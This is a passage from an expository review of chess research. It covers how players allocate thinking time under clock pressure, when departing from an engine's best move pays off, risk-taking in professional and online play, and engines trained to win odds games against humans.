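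The estimate still uses information that players lack. Russek and colleagues measured each move's uncertainty as the difference between its depth-1 and depth-15 scores, so a move counts as uncertain if the deep search changed its score a lot. Players would have to judge from experience which kinds of position are likely to contain surprises. Russek and colleagues do not claim to know how players do this, or that players consciously weigh the benefits of thinking longer against the time it takes.

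### Measuring the cost of time

Many studies of decision-making simply assume a cost for each second. Russek and colleagues estimated it from results. For each time limit, they sorted moves by the player's remaining time T and winning chances U, and calculated the share of games the player went on to win, V(T, U). The cost of t seconds is then

V(T, U) − V(T − t, U).

For instance, if players in level positions won 48 per cent of games with 90 seconds left and 46 per cent with 80, using those ten seconds would lower the chance of winning by 0.02. The researchers used only positions where the opponent had at least a minute left, or half a minute in one-minute games, because the two players' clocks tend to run down together.

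The cost rose faster than in proportion to the time spent, and it was higher for players with less time left. This can explain why thinking time levels off as the benefit grows. Suppose the cost is (t/T)². A player should then accept a calculation that brings a benefit of ΔU only if it takes no longer than

T · √ΔU.

With 100 seconds left, a benefit of 0.04 justifies up to 20 seconds of thought and a benefit of 0.16 justifies up to 40. Four times the benefit therefore justifies only twice the time, whereas it would justify four times as much if every second were equally valuable. With 50 seconds left, both limits are half as long.

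Using the measured drawbacks of thinking longer, the researchers calculated how long players should think on average. The predicted thinking times had the same general shape as the real ones. Both levelled off as the benefit of thinking grew, and both were longer in games with more starting time or a larger time bonus per move.

The estimates of how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning do not isolate the effect of the clock, because they compare different players and games. A player who has used more time to reach the same engine score may be playing worse that day or find the position more confusing, and would then win less often even with extra time. V also counts a draw as no better than a loss. But because the estimates do not depend on how long players thought about the move in question, they provide a much stricter test than values chosen to fit the thinking times.

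### The same position under different time limits

In a comparison of millions of positions, those with a high benefit may also differ in other ways that slow players down. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* by studying two positions that recurred often on Lichess in 2022 and 2023. In one, the depth-1 and depth-15 searches returned the same queen move, so the benefit was zero. In the other, the depth-1 search returned a bishop move, and the depth-15 search returned a queen move that raised the winning chances by about 15 percentage points. Each position supplied more than 12,000 moves, played under time limits from one minute to 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move.

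Players thought longer in games with more time, and the increase was much steeper in the position where thought could help. The quality of their moves also improved, but only in that position. Most of the improvement came between the fastest and the moderately fast time limits, and quality levelled off after that. Comparing players by the time left on their clocks gave similar results.

This supports the view that slow moves look bad in game records because they come from hard positions. When the position was the same, more time went with better moves. But players choose their time limits, so those playing one-minute games may differ from those playing 15-minute games. There were also only two positions, and the contrast between them could be due to something other than the benefit of thought, such as one being more familiar from a popular opening.

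In the position where thought could help, weaker players, given more time, lengthened their thinking the most and improved their moves the most. Stronger players already chose well in the fastest games. These results seem at first to conflict with the larger study, in which stronger players' thinking time more closely matched the benefit of thinking.

Both results can be true because the benefit of thinking calculated from an engine is the same for everyone in a given position, while the real benefit varies between players. A strong player who sees the right queen move at once gains little from thinking there. Across many positions, the same player may still be better than weaker players at noticing which ones need care. Extra time also led strong players to choose the same moves more often in this position, but the variety of moves among all players stayed about the same.

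### What makes professionals think longer

Professional games provide no direct measure of how much thinking helps, but the two studies of grandmasters show which factors are associated with longer decisions. The table gives the change in decision time, in seconds, associated with each factor when the others in that study's main analysis are held constant. A dash means the main analysis gives no estimate.

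| | Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) | Sunde and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more minutes on the clock | +47 | +57 |
| Complexity higher by one standard deviation | +12 | +9 |
| Best move a full pawn above the second best, instead of level | – | −34 |
| One more move already played | −0.8 | – |
| Player ahead by more than half a pawn | +29 | – |
| Player behind by more than half a pawn | −14 | – |

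Players think longer when they have more time left, as the theory predicts, since a minute is worth less to a player who has many. They also think longer in more complex positions, but this effect is surprisingly small, perhaps because the measure of complexity, an engine's search effort, captures little of what humans find hard. When Sunde and colleagues used the number of legal moves instead, an increase of one standard deviation, about 12 moves, was associated with 31 more seconds of thinking.

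The evaluation gap is harder to interpret. A large gap makes the best move easier to recognise, so players need to think less, but it also makes missing that move a more serious mistake. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* notes both effects. Players moved faster when the gap was large, so the move being easier to recognise seems to matter more than the higher stakes.

Strittmatter and colleagues describe the effect of the score inconsistently. They write in their introduction that players decide faster when they are well ahead or well behind. This holds in the raw comparison, where players who were ahead took 11 seconds less than players in level positions, and players who were behind took 73 seconds less. But with the clock, complexity and move number held constant, players who were ahead took 29 seconds longer. The value of computation does not obviously explain this, because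 a slip of a given size matters less to both players in a lopsided position, so both should have less reason to think. Players who are behind may have fewer sensible moves to choose from.

Human results may show some of the difficulty that engine scores don't measure. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines online positions that an engine scores as level but where one side tends to do better. Players on the other side thought longer, by about 23 per cent for each 0.10 shift in the results against them, while their opponents did not slow down. This fits the idea that players notice when their own task is hard and spend more time on it, but they may also slow down because they are confused, and gain little from the extra thought.

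### Are the players resource-rational?

Under resource rationality, the last second spent on each move should add the same amount to the player's expected score. If the sixth minute on move 15 adds 0.002 and a third minute on move 38 would add 0.010, the player should have saved that minute for move 38. Thinking longer where thought helps more is therefore not enough. Suppose the best plan is to spend ten seconds on routine moves and a minute on critical ones. Players who spend 20 and 30 seconds, or 5 seconds and four minutes, also think longer on critical moves, but they waste time.

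Russek and colleagues conclude that thinking time is "appropriately sensitive" to the value of computation. Their evidence shows that it is sensitive, but not whether players think for the right amount of time. To predict thinking times, they had to assume how long a human takes to complete each calculation, and they used Stockfish's search time multiplied by 20,000. They were free to choose that multiplier, and a different one would have made the predicted times longer or shorter, so the comparison tests only the pattern of thinking times.

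Even the pattern of thinking times fits only partly. Given the measured value of clock time, players should speed up as their remaining time falls, and two players with the same time left should think equally long about equally valuable decisions, whatever the original time limit. But remaining time had a weaker effect than predicted. Players were slowest in the middle of the game, and the original time limit affected their pace even when remaining time was the same. *An entropic barriers diffusion theory of decision-making in multiple alternative tasks* also reports faster moves at the beginning and end of play in more than 15 million five-minute games. Memorised openings can explain the fast start. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may also learn a typical pace for each time limit and keep to it instead of adjusting fully to the clock.

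A simpler theory might explain some of the same data. In many laboratory tasks, response times rise quickly at first and then more slowly as the number or difficulty of the options increases, a pattern known as Hick's law. If positions where thought helps more also tend to be harder, thinking time would level off too, even if players gave no weight to the time they used. Russek and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their account also explains the effects of the time limit and the time bonus. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need positions that are hard to assess but where a better move gains little.

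*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) finds that online blitz players rated 2,000 or more thought longest when the two best moves were about a tenth of a pawn apart. In a level position, choosing the better of the two gains only about one percentage point of expected score. The extra thought may still be worthwhile, because players don't know the gap in advance and may be checking that neither move loses. They may also need to rule out the third-best move, which might be a tempting blunder.

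Resource rationality is hard to refute because its defenders can nearly always give replies like these. They can also point to drawbacks of thinking that nobody has measured, such as mental effort. Russek and colleagues were able to find mismatches because they estimated the drawbacks from game results, which left less room for such replies.

Time trouble is the clearest sign that players misallocate their thinking time. The world champions studied by Vidulich and Tsang thought longest early in the game, then had to hurry just before move 40, when they played worst. In the tournaments studied by Sunde and colleagues, players spent about 75 seconds less per move between moves 30 and 39 than at other times. This was a large reduction, since the average move took 2.7 minutes. Saving a few minutes early on might have prevented some of the later errors.

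These figures don't prove that the early thinking was excessive. A good plan at move 15 can make the next twenty moves easier, and a player can't yet know how difficult move 38 will be. Average errors also don't measure how much another minute would have helped at either stage. Researchers could test this by limiting some randomly chosen players to, say, five minutes on each move before move 25, while giving them the same total time as everyone else. If those players scored better, the others must have been thinking too long early in the game.

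There is some evidence that weaker players are more prone to overthinking. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, by Sunde and colleagues, cites Greg Howard's *A check for rational inattention* (2024) for this finding. It also cites work by Gill and Prowse on a laboratory guessing game, in which people made worse decisions when they thought longer than usual. That result has the same weakness as the link between slow moves and errors in chess, because people may think longer when they are already struggling.

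Experiments that set the time limit avoid this weakness. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe one by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) that used four-in-a-row, a simpler board game than chess. Players given more time per move planned further ahead but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more as they searched deeper. If so, the value of extra thought depends on how well a player can concentrate as well as on the position and the clock.

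## When does departing from the engine's choice pay?

Departing from the engine's best move can help a player in three ways. The player's move can score better than the move an engine of equal strength would choose in the same position. It can have more practical value than the strong engine's choice, meaning it gets a better average result against an opponent who makes mistakes. It can also save time or effort that the player needs later in the game.

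The same move can succeed by one of these standards and fail by the others. Suppose a grandmaster thinks for half an hour and plays a move that the strong engine scores at 0.00, because one reply draws and all the others lose. An engine of the grandmaster's strength picks a quiet move that scores +0.30. By these scores, the grandmaster's move is worse. But nine opponents in ten would miss the drawing reply, so the move wins nine games in ten, unless having half an hour less on the clock leads the grandmaster to make a mistake later.

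### Players who are ahead and players who are behind

Strittmatter and colleagues tested whether a player's standing in the game affects the comparison with the equal-strength engine. They counted a player as ahead or behind if the strong engine scored the position more than half a pawn from level. Players who were ahead made 24.5 per cent of the moves, and players who were behind made 21.3 per cent.

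When grandmasters are behind, they make better deviations 3.1 percentage points more often than in level positions and worse ones 2.5 points less often. When they are ahead, they make worse deviations 7.9 points more often, while the rate of better ones hardly changes. The table compares these main estimates, in percentage points, with those from three other versions of the analysis. Brackets mark figures that can't be distinguished from zero.

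| Version of the analysis | Behind: better | Behind: worse | Behind: better minus worse | Ahead: better | Ahead: worse | Ahead: better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +3.1 | −2.5 | +5.5 | (+0.1) | +7.9 | −7.8 |
| Komodo as the equal-strength engine | +2.0 | −2.1 | +4.2 | (−0.3) | +6.3 | −6.6 |
| Without positions scored exactly 0.00 | (+0.6) | −5.9 | +6.5 | −2.3 | +4.5 | −6.8 |
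| Comparing different players and games too | +1.4 | +4.0 | −2.5 | (+0.3) | +3.3 | −2.9 |

Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that players who are behind try harder because of loss aversion, with a level position as their reference point. Players who are ahead might lose focus or accept a weaker move to keep the position safe or simple.

Players who are ahead do worse relative to the engine in every version of the analysis, and the effect grows with the lead. The balance of better over worse deviations drops by 5.9 points when the lead is between 0.3 and 0.7 pawns, and by 11.4 points when it exceeds 1.6 pawns.

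The finding about players who are behind is much less secure. If positions scored exactly 0.00 are excluded, the increase in better deviations almost disappears, and the improvement comes entirely from a drop in worse ones. When the researchers compared different players and games as well, the 5.5-point improvement became a 2.5-point decline.

The result also reverses when the size of each deviation counts. On the compressed pawn scale, players who are behind average 0.011 lower than in level positions, and players who are ahead average 0.047 lower. Players who are behind may beat the engine's move more often but lose more when they fall short of it. Pawn units exaggerate differences in lopsided positions, though, so this is not clear evidence of worse play either.

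### Why falling behind can look like an improvement

Players often fall behind by making a mistake while the position is still level, so the mistake counts among their moves from level positions. The moves they make once behind then look good by comparison, even if they are no more careful than before.

Strittmatter and colleagues write that their comparison with the equal-strength engine rules out mechanical effects of this kind, such as regression to the mean. But only the human's errors change the standing in the game, because the next position always comes from the human game, whatever move the engine chose. Selecting level positions in which players fell behind therefore selects positions where the human erred, and in many of them the engine did not.

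The distortion can be large. Suppose a player and the engine each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious error on every move, whatever the standing, and the player's first error leaves them behind for the rest of the game. In games with 27 scored moves per player, a regression that compares each move only with the same player's other moves in that game would show the balance improving by about 8 points once the player was behind, even though the true improvement is zero. This happens because the estimate comes only from games in which the standing changed, and each of those games includes an error made while the player was level.

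In real games, the opponent's errors also change the standing, players recover, and some are already behind when the scored moves begin. The actual distortion may therefore be smaller than 8 points, but it could still account for all 5.5 points that Strittmatter and colleagues found.

Comparing different games avoids this problem but creates another, because a player in poor form is more likely both to fall behind and to keep making mistakes. This makes players who are behind look worse than they would on an ordinary day. The true effect of being behind probably lies between the two estimates, and it may be zero.

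Similar distortions affect the results for players who are ahead. A player who loses a lead has usually made a mistake, and that mistake counts as a move made while ahead, so the 7.8-point decline is probably too large. But in a comparison of different games, good form should make players who are ahead look better than they are, and they still do 2.9 points worse. So grandmasters with an advantage probably play more moves that score below the engine's.

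### Betting on the opponent's reply

Departing from the engine's best move may still be a good decision, because real opponents often miss the best reply. Strittmatter and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that some deviations may reflect players' beliefs about the mistakes their opponents will make.

Suppose that the engine's first choice leads to a certain draw, worth half a point. A riskier move loses to one particular reply and wins against all the others. If the opponent finds that reply with probability q, the riskier move earns an average of

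q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q.

Departing from the engine's choice with a move that loses to the correct reply is worthwhile if the opponent finds that reply less than half the time. The engine scores the move as a loss no matter how likely the opponent is to find the reply.

The same gamble can be good for one player and bad for another, depending on what they give up. If the engine's choice would earn s points on average, the gamble raises the expected score when q, the chance that the opponent finds the reply, is less than 1 − s. A player with a nearly won game (s = 0.9) should therefore gamble only if q is below 10 per cent, while a player with a nearly lost game (s = 0.1) should gamble whenever q is below 90 per cent. Players who want the highest expected score should complicate the game when behind and avoid complications when ahead, even if they are not loss-averse.

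A player who sensibly avoids complications can look careless when judged by the engine's scores. Suppose White can win a rook in a complicated position that the engine scores at +5.00, or exchange queens and reach an endgame that it scores at +2.50. Suppose also that White goes wrong and loses the complicated position 8 per cent of the time, lets the endgame slip to a draw 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise wins. The complicated position is then worth 0.92 points on average and the endgame 0.99, so exchanging queens gains 0.07 points even though the engine scores it two and a half pawns lower.

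This might explain why grandmasters who are ahead make so many worse deviations. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation, because players who were ahead thought longer about their moves, other things being equal. But Strittmatter and colleagues did not check whether these deviations led to better results. They would have to compare how often players in similar winning positions won after a worse deviation and after matching the engine.

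How well a gamble works also depends on the opponent. In the endgames that Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied, when nine in ten legal moves were mistakes, amateurs made a mistake about 38 per cent of the time and tournament players about 8 per cent. If a gamble wins whenever the opponent makes a mistake and loses otherwise, it is worth about 0.38 points against those amateurs and 0.08 against the tournament players. Neither is enough to justify giving up a draw, which is worth 0.5, but against the amateurs the gamble would be worth trying from any position that otherwise earns less than 0.38 points on average.

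*Gambits* (2021) applies this reasoning to gambits, openings in which a player gives up material for an attack. It uses a database of master games to estimate how likely the defender is to choose each reply, and predicts that gambits will succeed more often against weaker defenders. *Depth of Satisficing* also discusses traps, which work only if the opponent stops searching too soon.

Strong players have long considered the opponent when choosing a move. Magnus Carlsen reportedly said that he tries to choose the moves that are most unpleasant for his opponent. In *Risk & Bluff in Chess*, the grandmaster Vladimir Tukmakov (2015) quotes the former world champion Mikhail Tal as saying that a player who wants to convince an opponent that two times two is five must still know that it is four. Both players can see every piece, so a bluff works only if the opponent fails to calculate correctly.

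Whether a departure from the engine's choice makes sense depends on the match or tournament standing as well as the position. A player who must win to stay in a knockout gains nothing from a draw, so the gamble in the first example is worth taking even if the opponent is very likely to find the right reply. In game nine of the 2026 title match, Gukesh was two points behind and chose the Modern Defence to try to narrow the gap, according to Lichess. He had a slight edge at times, but the game was drawn and the deficit was unchanged.

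Players who lead a match sometimes gamble too. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes how Sindarov, already leading, surprised Gukesh with a risky opening called the Hyperaccelerated Dragon. On move 13 Sindarov gave up a rook for a minor piece. The sacrifice put pressure on Gukesh's king and clock, and he blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later. One game cannot show whether quieter play would have scored less on average.

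### Risk-taking in the World Cup

In *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* (2024), Carow and Witzig studied how much risk professionals take in the FIDE World Cup, a knockout tournament run by the World Chess Federation. They analysed about 162,000 moves from the six World Cups between 2013 and 2023. They left out moves after move 40, forced moves and obvious recaptures. The players' average rating was 2,674.

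To measure risk, they trained a neural network on about 71 million moves by players rated at least 2,400. The network predicts how much a strong player will lose, in hundredths of a pawn, when choosing a move in a given position, which they call the position's difficulty. For each World Cup move, they then took the opponent's five best replies, according to Stockfish at depth 15, and calculated how much the difficulty of the player's next decision varied across those replies. A move is risky by this measure if the player's next decision could be easy or hard depending on the reply.

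Carow and Witzig give an example from a 2021 game between Brkic and Barrientos. Stockfish's best move for Barrientos, who had Black, was to start a counterattack by advancing a pawn to f4. Barrientos instead moved a pawn to b6, the engine's fifth choice, which was 1.15 pawns worse. The standard deviation in the difficulty of Black's next decision would have been about 0.21 pawns after f4, compared with 0.05 after b6. Carow and Witzig point out that a dislike of risk could explain such a choice. But 1.15 pawns is a lot to give up for a more predictable position, and Barrientos may simply have missed the stronger move.

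Carow and Witzig mainly asked how time pressure affects risk. Each World Cup match starts with two classical games, and if the score is level, the players continue with pairs of faster games. The rules set the time limits, so Carow and Witzig used the differences between them to estimate the effect of remaining time. Having one minute less lowered their measure of risk by 0.12 per cent, so having an hour less would lower it by about 7 per cent, which is only 4 per cent of a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale they used. The effect was two and a half times as large in games that a player had to win to stay in the tournament.

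The direction of this small effect depends on the method. When Carow and Witzig did not use the differences between time limits, players with less time tended to make slightly riskier moves. They think this is because risky moves use up time. Their preferred estimate avoids that problem but assumes that, apart from the clock's effect, risk would change the same way over the course of classical and fast games. This assumption could fail if players prepare different openings for fast games. Without the classical games, the estimate is too imprecise to show any effect.

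Carow and Witzig also found that players took more risk after a mistake. The measure of risk was about 10 per cent higher when a player's previous move had lost at least half a pawn. They call this "strategic loss aversion", but a player who has just made a mistake usually has less to lose, so gambling can also be the best way to raise the expected score.

There was less evidence that players take more risk simply because they are behind. The researchers found a clear relationship when they included positions up to four or five pawns from level. They found no clear relationship in the full sample, or in positions within two or three pawns of level, where the result is most uncertain.

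The study provides only weak evidence on whether risk pays. In decisive games, the player who took more risk was more likely to win. But the researchers caution that the causal direction is unclear, and a player with a strong attack may have more risky moves to choose from. Risk was also unrelated to whether a game was drawn, although one would expect gambles to produce fewer draws.

One reason may be that the measure estimates how hard the player's own next decision will be, not how likely the opponent is to go wrong. A move that sets the opponent a very hard problem can count as safe if every reply leaves the player with an easy decision. The measure is also imprecise. The network's squared error was only about 3 per cent lower than that of a simple linear method trained on a tenth of the data.

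### Adjusting risk to the opponent

*Risk-taking in adversarial games* (Holdaway and Vul, 2021) uses a measure closer to practical value in its analysis of more than a billion online games. According to Carow and Witzig, the measure is how much the engine's score varies between the opponent's possible replies, with each reply weighted by how often people play it.

Suppose that 40 per cent of opponents find the reply that leaves the player three pawns down, while the other 60 per cent choose one that leaves the player three pawns up. The average score is

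0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × (+3) = +0.6,

and the standard deviation is about 2.9 pawns. An engine that assumes the best reply scores the move at −3, though on average the player ends up more than half a pawn ahead. After a quiet move, all the usual replies might lead to scores within a tenth of a pawn of one another, so the risk would be close to zero.

Holdaway and Vul found that players' willingness to take risks depends on their standing in the game and on the opponent, and that experts and novices adjust differently to the opponent. Players also took more risk after a blunder, as in the World Cup. The study included only replies that people had played more than 100 times, so its findings probably apply more to openings than to later positions, which rarely recur.

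These findings show that players adjust their risk-taking, but not that the adjustments earn points. In at least one case, the adjustments seem to lose points. Gerdes and Gränsmark studied 1.4 million games played by experts over 11 years. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Gender risk-aversion, using data from chess* (2010), men chose more aggressive strategies against women, even though this lowered their chance of winning. A player who departs from sound play after misjudging the opponent loses both engine score and practical value.

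### Engines that play for mistakes

The clearest evidence that objectively weaker moves can score better comes from engines that start without one of their pieces. Such an engine would lose against good play, so it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, has special versions for these "odds games".

The developers of engines that play at odds began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as the weaker player. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The engine often has to accept an even worse position, for instance by giving up a couple of pawns in addition to the piece it started without.

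*One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that networks trained for particular handicaps were then much stronger than contempt alone. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, explains that the developers trained the network on games between its earlier version and a program that imitates strong human players. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that this network could recognise difficult positions without the contempt setting and needed less search to choose reasonable moves. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the search itself to favour more challenging positions, which made engines much stronger in odds games.

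Searching further does not always help such an engine. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, whose author is unsure of some details, an earlier version got worse when it searched beyond about 1,000 steps, because it would "refute its best ideas". The search would find the opponent's best defence, which a human would often miss.

The table shows how these engines did against strong players. The result against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, comes from Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The other rook-odds results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

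| Missing piece | Opponents | Starting time, plus time per move | Games | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 18 | 83% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | Players rated 1,900–2,463 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 31 | 71% |

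Playing strength alone would probably not produce these results. Marcogio9 compares the match against Lenderman with three earlier matches in which Komodo Dragon, a very strong engine, also gave grandmasters a knight but scored only 33 per cent. The opponents were different and the engines were not equally strong, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of playing for mistakes. But the specialised networks also beat earlier versions of Leela that relied on contempt alone, which suggests that learning what people find difficult helps.

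A player with an advantage can also simplify the position. In the five games that humans won at the Jerusalem tournament, they simplified into winning endgames. The engine usually won through deep complications, in which its opponents eventually overlooked something. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess' measure of accuracy, while some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. Part of this gap may be a result of winning, because accurate play is easier once a game is nearly won.

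Opponents with more time were much harder to confuse. The Leela Chess Zero project calculates that the engine, playing without a rook, performed at a rating of about 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in classical games. The difference probably overstates the effect of extra time, because the engine's performance tended to rise with the strength of its opponents, and the blitz opponents were almost 550 points stronger on average.

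Human players cannot safely copy this approach in every position. The engine calculates far better than its opponents, so it can usually assess the risk of a gamble and exploit the mistakes that follow. It also has little to lose when it starts a rook down. Its success shows that complicating a lost position can work, but a player who tries this in a level position risks losing a game they might otherwise have drawn.

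### Saving time for later moves

A quick move that scores slightly below the engine's choice helps a player if the time it saves is worth more than the score it gives up. Researchers have measured the value of the time better than they have measured how much score players give up to save it.

In the grandmaster games of Strittmatter and colleagues, having an extra hour improved the balance of better over worse deviations by 6.4 percentage points. At that rate, an extra minute would improve it by about 0.11 points on each move. The total over the next 20 moves would be at most 2.1 points, because the player will use the minute at some stage. A player would therefore have to save a minute in almost 50 games to gain one better deviation on balance.

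This is only an average, and a minute is worth far more to a player who is short of time.

A little extra time can matter a lot in very fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which an engine started without its queen and its titled opponents started without a knight. The players initially had three minutes each or an equivalent limit, and the organisers later added one second per move. The engine's performance rating was more than 100 points higher under the faster limits. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so the added seconds gave a winner over a minute extra. But most of the slower games took place after the players had gained experience against the engine, which may also have helped them.

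The loss from moving quickly is harder to measure, because game records don't show which move a player would have found with more thought. Greg Howard's 2024 study of online chess comes closest to weighing this loss against the value of the time saved. According to Carow and Witzig, Howard used differences between time limits to study the trade-off between looking for a better move and keeping time for later. Skilled players handled this trade-off better than weaker ones, and an existing feature of an online chess platform could help players allocate their time better. This is evidence that some players could gain by moving sooner, but it doesn't show which individual departures were worthwhile. None of these studies measured mental effort, so there is no comparable evidence on whether saving it makes departures worthwhile.

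### Where intuition might help

Strittmatter and colleagues' data connect how quickly players moved with only one kind of payoff, outscoring an engine of equal strength. That connection is weak evidence of intuition, because a program that stopped searching early in easy positions could produce it too.

Players who are behind seem to do well against the engine, and their advantage grows by about 0.4 percentage points with each extra minute of thought. If quick intuition explained the advantage, it should be largest on their fastest moves, so these results support that explanation even less.

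No comparable evidence connects practical value with human intuition. Grandmasters may well sense which moves an opponent will find unpleasant, but the studies of risk did not test whether they do so by recognition or calculation. Carow and Witzig say that their data cannot identify the mechanism. They suggest that players with more time may take more risks because they know they can still work out a difficult position. The handicap engines show that a program can learn from experience which positions people find hard, but they combine this knowledge with far more calculation than a human can do.

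The main benefit of intuition could be saving time, since a player whose first idea is usually good loses little by stopping early. But the players in the experiments on first ideas weren't playing full games, so they couldn't use the time they saved on later moves.
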